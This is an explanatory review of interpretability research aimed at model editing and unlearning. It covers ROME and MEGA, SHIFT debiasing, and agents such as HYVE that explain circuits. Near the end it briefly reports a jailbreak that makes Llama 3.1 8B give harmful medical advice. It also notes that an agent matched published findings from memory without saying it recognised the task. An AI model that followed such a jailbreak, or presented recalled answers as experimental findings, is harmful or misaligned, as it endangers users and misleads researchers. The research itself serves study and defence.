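Causal tracing looks for a place to edit before anyone has changed the model. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, instead studied GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B after applying ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, or a method that puts the new fact in the prompt. They measured how much each attention or MLP layer helps an answer when its output joins the residual stream:

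contribution = ln p(answer | stream + output) − ln p(answer | stream)

They calculated how the edits changed these contributions, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each method. In the successful edits, the contributions of middle and late attention layers to the new answer increased most, while attention and MLP layers together worked against the old one. Part of the contrast with failed edits follows from the formula, because the contributions add up to the answer's total gain in log-probability through the network. This total has to be larger when an edit succeeds, so only its distribution over the layers is informative.

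The distribution doesn't show which weights changed. ROME edited an MLP matrix in layer 5 of Llama 2, but most of the gain appeared in later attention layers. Similarly, the Eiffel Tower edit appeared far downstream in its attribution graph.

Cao and colleagues used the pattern to design MEGA, a steering method that learns a linear map from activations on prompts about the old fact to activations that go with the new one. MEGA applies the map at the last token over a range of layers, and a separate detector turns MEGA on only for prompts close to the edited fact.

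The location was tested by moving fixed-width ranges of layers through GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, which is close to testing random locations of equal size. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer on 120 CounterFact edits. MEGA steers the residual stream just after attention writes to it, and the middle column shows the results of steering only the attention output.

| Layers steered | Attention output only | Stream after attention (MEGA) |
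|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| 15–40 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 22–47 | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| 0–16 | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 20–36 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| 31–47 | 22.5% | 100% |

For the attention output alone, the layer ranges that attribution suggested, 15–40 and 20–36, were the best of their width. For MEGA itself, any middle or late range worked. Attribution therefore ruled out early layers but wasn't needed to choose among the others. SAKE, an earlier method that always steers the last layer, also gave the new answer 99 percent of the time, but it succeeded on 85 percent of rewordings, compared with MEGA's 93 percent.

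The location also did little to protect other facts. In Llama 2, the score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged was 88.8 percent in every setting tested, including MLP steering that almost never produced the new answer. This suggests that the detector, which was the same throughout, determined the score. MEGA did not always beat weight editing either. On a dataset that tests the wider consequences of an edit, it averaged 0.42 in Llama 2, while ROME averaged 0.50.

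### Suppressing a fact, then replacing it

In *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, Ngugi (2025) tried to make the small model Phi-3-mini answer that Google developed PyTorch, a machine learning library from Meta. Ngugi ranked the model's modules by activation size, two kinds of patching effect and gradient size, and kept the ten that were in the top tenth on at least two of these measures. These were in MLP layers 16, 18 and 23 and attention layers 20 and 22. Ngugi then trained a small adapter, which rescales activations in these modules, to make the model answer "I am not sure who developed PyTorch". After merging this adapter into the model, Ngugi trained a second one to make it answer "Google".

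The final model gave the new answer to 98.5 percent of the test questions and avoided the old one on 96 percent. But the test repeated 20 wordings ten times each, and the adapters had trained on the same 20. On 100 unrelated facts, its accuracy was 72 percent, compared with about 40 percent for one adapter trained directly on "Google" and about 20 percent for LoRA.

Ngugi credits the location for much of this improvement. However, the reported comparisons vary the type of adapter and the number of training stages, and none applies the same two stages to random modules or to the whole model. The experiment also covers only one fact in one model.

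The old fact was still in the model after the edit and could return, for example when a user vouched for it. Ngugi calls this "soft forgetting" and sees it as an advantage, because it allows more control over when the model uses the fact. For someone who wanted to remove the fact, the edit would have failed.

### Software finds the features and a person chooses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, divided the work between software and people. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

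activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. As in an attribution graph, many of the features respond to something recognizable, such as feminine pronouns.

The researchers trained a classifier on activations from Pythia 70M or Gemma 2 2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore get every answer right by using gender. To prevent this, Marks and colleagues developed a procedure called SHIFT:

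1. Software estimates each feature's effect on the classifier by integrated gradients and keeps the largest. This gave 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. People look at texts that activate each feature and words it promotes, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. They judged 55 of Pythia's features and 43 of Gemma's irrelevant.
3. Software sets the irrelevant features to zero. The classifier can then train again on the same biased data.

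The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns in the table show how accurately the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50 percent is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
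|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

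Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the automated search clearly found features that mattered. This control is weaker evidence about the human judgement, because people rejected 82 percent of the features the software found in Pythia and 93 percent in Gemma. A test of their judgement would remove a random 55 of Pythia's 67 features, or all 46 of Gemma's, and then retrain. The main results don't include such a test. They do compare the people's choice with features chosen using balanced labels, which the people didn't have, and in Pythia the people's choice did at least as well. But any two sets of 55 from the same 67 features share at least 43.

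The task may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing only the 10 features found directly after Pythia's token vectors gave 85.6 percent accuracy on professions and 72.3 percent on the worst group, close to the result of removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts, which requires no search inside the network, worked even better when the classifier read an earlier layer, with 93.7 and 89.2 percent. The reply also mentions promising results from later experiments on more complex datasets.

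Even the simple solution depends on someone deciding that gender shouldn't count. In the biased data, gender and profession always agree, so no score calculated from the labels could show which one the classifier was meant to use. A person can tell because they know what the classifier is for. Unlike tracing a circuit by hand, this didn't require anyone to work out how the features interact.

SHIFT requires parts that a person can interpret. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version for neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to select 55 neurons in Pythia, removing those neurons raised accuracy on professions to only 75.5 percent, because they also helped to identify the profession. Whole attention heads and MLP layers are likely to serve mixed purposes too.

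When features are chosen automatically, how well an intervention works can depend on the rule used to score them. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed features from Gemma 2 9B to reduce its biases while keeping its ability to recognize demographic groups. Choosing features by attribution worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, but choosing them by correlation was more effective for bias about education.

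### What each aim demands

Most of these interventions didn't have to remove any knowledge from the model. A model that refuses to give a legal opinion may still contain legal knowledge, and SHIFT only had to stop a classifier from using gender. Ngugi wanted to suppress a stored fact, but only in answers to ordinary questions about it.

There is a good reason to expect such changes to demand less of a localization. To change the response to a familiar kind of prompt, it can be enough to act strongly on one route to the output. Removing knowledge means dealing with every route that some other question might use. Suppose there are five routes, and a method has an 80 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others:

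chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

chance of finding all five = 0.8⁵ = 33%

The numbers are invented and real routes would overlap, but the same method could still be a good guide for the first purpose and a poor one for the second. Guo and colleagues saw something like this when the attribution patching edit removed "basketball" from the original format but not from multiple choice.

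By the same reasoning, many locations should work when the aim is only to change a response, and they often did. Randomly chosen heads learned the new languages, and MEGA worked in any range of late layers. An automatically found location can therefore be good enough without being better than one that takes much less work to choose.

Location mattered more when the intervention could only switch components off. Removing random features did not improve the biased classifier, and switching off random heads did much less damage than switching off the circuit. When those random heads were trained, however, the model learned the task. Training can make up for a poor choice of location because it changes what a component does, while ablation can only remove what the component already does. This may be why attribution looks more useful in SHIFT than in the language experiments, although the two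 also differ in the task and the size of the components they change.

None of the five projects tested the same locations for both a change of response and lasting removal. Marks and colleagues retrained their changed classifier on the biased data, and it did not go back to using gender. But the irrelevant features stayed at zero during this retraining, so the result doesn't show whether further training of the language model itself would undo the change. Kasliwal and colleagues postponed testing attacks that use the edited model's weights, so their refusal rates are more relevant to a model behind a company's interface than to one whose weights anyone can download.

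## Can software take over the tracing that people do?

Algorithms such as ACDC and EAP return a list of components or edges, but people still have to work out what each one does. In the hand-traced circuit for the Greater-Than task, for example, attention heads bring the starting year to the last token, where four MLP layers make later years more likely. ACDC returns 68 edges that include the right components, but it doesn't identify their roles. Someone editing a model's knowledge needs to know these roles to distinguish the layers that look up a fact from the heads that extract it.

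In 2026, two groups tried to automate this step with agents, which are language models that can run experiments, read the results and choose what to do next. Both agents start from a list of the circuit's components, so they explain the components that a search has already found and don't look for any it missed.

### An agent that proposes and tests roles

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It gets 20 prompts for a task and some initial measurements, then studies each component separately in a repeated cycle:

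1. Read the results of the last experiments.
2. Propose three to five explanations that fit them.
3. Choose the next experiments and state the purpose of each.

Claude can look at attention weights, convert a component's output into logits, or patch activations, and it can write new prompts for these tests. On average, it used 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. It then groups the components whose descriptions match.

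For one of the IOI name mover heads, the agent tested prompts with other verbs, a third person, and companies in place of people. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that name as the recipient. This is close to the published account, but it attributes the selection of the name to this head, when that selection depends on the S-inhibition heads earlier in the circuit. Studying components one at a time makes this kind of mistake easy.

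The researchers tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained.

| Task | Published roles | Components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking which object is in a box | 4 | 64 heads | Llama 7B |
| Naming an object's colour | 3 | 27 heads | GPT-2 Medium |
| IOI | 6 | 18 heads | GPT-2 Small |
| IOI | 7 | 14 heads | Pythia 160M |
| Greater-Than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLP layers | GPT-2 Small |
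| Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads | GPT-2 Small |

As the judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published roles. The agent's descriptions rarely matched the human accounts completely, but the researchers call its results competitive. A simpler system, in which Claude received one fixed batch of results and wrote a description straight away, did about as well.

Matching a description to one of a few roles is much easier than getting every detail right. On Greater-Than, the attention heads all have one of the two published roles and the MLP layers all have the other, so the type of component is enough to identify the role.

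### Memorized papers and doubtful answers

A model's findings can also match a published account because that account was in its training data. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without tools, its answer placed 16 of the 18 heads in their published roles. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms, so someone reading only those descriptions would probably not have noticed that it already had information about the circuit.

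Claude could also guess the steps of a circuit it did not recognize. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, it outlined a similar sequence from the example prompt alone.

To see how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled versions of themselves:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.7, that name keeps a weight of about 0.24, while the shuffling gives another token about 0.56. But if the shuffling differs from prompt to prompt, only the right name keeps reappearing, and an agent that sees ten prompts could still find the pattern.

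Some disagreements may come from errors in the human accounts. The published analysis of Pythia 160M calls one head a previous token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. In the box-tracking circuit, the analysts labeled 40 heads as fetching the right object. When the researchers tested these heads on 500 prompts, 28 of them attended most to the right object less than half the time, and one did so in only 2 percent of cases. The heads might still contribute as a group, but they differ widely in how often they attend most to the right object.

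### Swapping heads

To avoid depending on human accounts, the researchers propose testing whether the components in a group are interchangeable. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They separately swap the weights that determine where each head attends and the weights that determine what it writes:

distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after the first swap + √JSD after the second swap)

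JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same. The researchers then calculate a silhouette score for each head:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages over all heads.

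| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average run | Single-pass system, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems produce groups that are more cohesive than random ones but usually less cohesive than the published groups. The agent looks worse by this measure than it did in the judge's scores. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the best run on acronyms reached 0.30, well above the published groups' score.

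The swap test checks only the grouping, so an agent could group two heads correctly and still describe both wrongly. It also covers only attention heads, so checking a description of the MLP layers that look up facts would require a different test.

### HYVE and circuits with known roles

HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, faced a test with less risk of memorization. Its developers took 84 small models from InterpBench, whose circuits come from known programs, and left out the two IOI tasks. They used the programs to label 163 components with one of five roles:

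- An **indicator** detects a property of a token.
- A **mapper** transforms a value at each position.
- A **combiner** merges several signals.
- An **aggregator** summarizes several positions.
- A **router** moves content from one position to another.

For each component, HYVE writes code to observe its activations, proposes a role, and runs an intervention to test it. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis, up to three in total. It receives the five labels only after finishing its experiments.

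One of the small models outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". HYVE found that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was very different from its output for other letters, and proposed that this layer detects "x". Patching the layer's output between the two kinds of token changed the model's answers almost exactly as predicted.

HYVE was less accurate about the head that calculates the fraction. In one description, it wrote that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens, but the head attends evenly to all earlier tokens and averages the detector's signal. One of HYVE's planned tests was to replace the head's output with its average. This can show that the model needs the head, but not how the head divides its attention.

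The table shows results, as percentages, with four language models running HYVE. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions and the overall account of the task. Each graded its own accounts of the task slightly higher than the other did, but only the lower grade counted, which limits this bias. Partly correct descriptions earned half a point.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
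|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role label | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Description score | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Task identified | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code ran without error | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The label scores look better than they are. In this benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLP components are mappers and 32 of the 43 attention components are aggregators. Labeling every MLP component a mapper and every attention component an aggregator would be right 64 percent of the time without any experiments. The description scores are more informative, but the best is only 59 percent.

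The stronger models rarely made mistakes in forming hypotheses but had more trouble testing them. The developers checked 17 components by hand and found that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each gave a hypothesis that followed fully from its observations for 16 of them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed, often because of mistakes with array shapes or library functions. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests left out part of the hypothesis more often than GPT-5.4's did.

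An agent can also summarize a task correctly without testing anything, so a correct summary is poor evidence that it has understood the circuit. HYVE running on Claude identified 75 percent of the tasks with its testing stage and 65 percent without it. The developers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HYVE did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

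### A newer circuit in Llama 3

The developers also tried HYVE on ten components of an ordinarily trained model, Llama 3 8B. The components come from a circuit that adds three numbers, and some of them appear important but have little effect when disabled. The circuit was published after the reported training cut-offs of the three commercial models, so memorization is less likely. The developers used their own interventions to determine each component's reference role, and three people rated HYVE's descriptions.

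Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong, even though it had the best description score on the small models. Ten components are a weak basis for ranking the models, but the results show that success on planted circuits may not carry over.

Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because its output favoured that answer. The output of the last MLP layer, for example, strongly favours the right sum, but disabling the layer lowers accuracy only from 100 to 99 percent.

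Claude's tests of one attention head revealed a role that an ordinary ranking by individual effects would miss. Claude first proposed that the head was a main route for the third number, but disabling it did no harm. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and disabled it together with two stronger heads. Accuracy fell much further than when only those two were disabled. In the developers' own measurements, disabling the backup as well lowered accuracy from 41 to 12 percent. Someone trying to remove a behaviour would want to know about such a head.

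### Tracing larger models

Tracing a circuit takes more work in a larger model. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, while Chinchilla 70B has 5,120. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could still trace a circuit in a model of that size. They studied how Chinchilla chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 26 percent, about the same as guessing, and the 70-billion-parameter version scores 68 percent.

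The final logits are approximately a sum of contributions from every component, so the researchers could calculate all the direct effects together. They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that supplied 80 percent of the total positive effect on the right letter. Patching all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer recovered most of the model's performance on that answer.

Some of these heads, which they called correct letter heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Earlier heads bring them information from the text of that answer. To learn how the correct letter heads recognize the right letter, the researchers compressed the signals that control their attention into three dimensions, without harming performance on the usual questions. They suspected that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second".

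This explanation was only partly right. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced signals recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla did badly on those questions. They conclude that existing methods for finding components scale well, but that their own understanding of what the components represent is still incomplete.

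They also deliberately left out how Chinchilla retrieves the knowledge needed to answer the question, the part that matters most for editing facts. But the heads they did explain matter for tests of unlearning. An edit that damaged those heads could make a model fail multiple-choice questions about basketball players while leaving its knowledge of their sport intact, though its score on other multiple-choice questions should then fall too.

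More recent work on large models relies mainly on attribution graphs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier analyses in which people interpreted such graphs by hand for a version of Claude Haiku, a commercial model. In one graph, the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first recalling Texas and then Austin. This is a form of factual recall, but nobody seems to have published an account of fact lookup in the largest current models as detailed as the one for athletes in Pythia. Outside researchers also can't run these experiments on models whose weights are private.

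### Automating the graphs

People usually make an attribution graph readable by sorting its features or neurons into groups, such as "Texas" or "say Austin". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to group the features. On questions like the Dallas one, it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. A language model that knows Dallas is in Texas could guess that step in advance, so this test is easier than one on an unfamiliar mechanism. Patel, Zhang and Hu also had software annotate 1,000 graphs and flag the interesting ones for people to review.

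ADAG groups neurons by two measurements: how much each word of the prompt contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the measurements from the description. Arora and colleagues score a description by the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On the capitals task in Llama 3.1 8B, human and automatic descriptions did about equally well on the prompt's words, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77, but the automatic ones did better on the next tokens, at 0.81 against 0.65. However, ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest correlation, which favours the automatic descriptions on this measure.

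### From an explanation to an edit

The price of running an agent is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Running HYVE with Claude on the whole benchmark cost about $148, or roughly $0.90 per component. At that rate, describing Chinchilla's 45 components would cost about $41, plus the much larger cost of running Chinchilla itself. By comparison, the athlete project took more than half a year of full-time work. HYVE's developers recommend using agents to assist human researchers and keeping failed or incomplete tests visible so that people can check them.

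An agent could help someone choose which weights to edit by sorting a circuit's components into those that look up a fact, those that pass it on and those that act as backups. Gemini's mistakes on the addition circuit show how this could go wrong. If an agent wrongly concludes that a component causes the answer because it carries a strong signal for it, the person would edit weights near the end of the network, where some of the least durable edits have been made. Neither agent study tested the recall of stored facts about people or places, so the agents' error rates on lookup layers are unknown.

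No published experiment seems to have used an agent's explanation to choose which weights to edit or which facts to unlearn. Arora and colleagues come closest. They report that ADAG found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice, and that steering these groups changed the model's behaviour. Steering doesn't change the weights, so this result doesn't show whether an automatically written explanation can be used to find where to make a lasting change.
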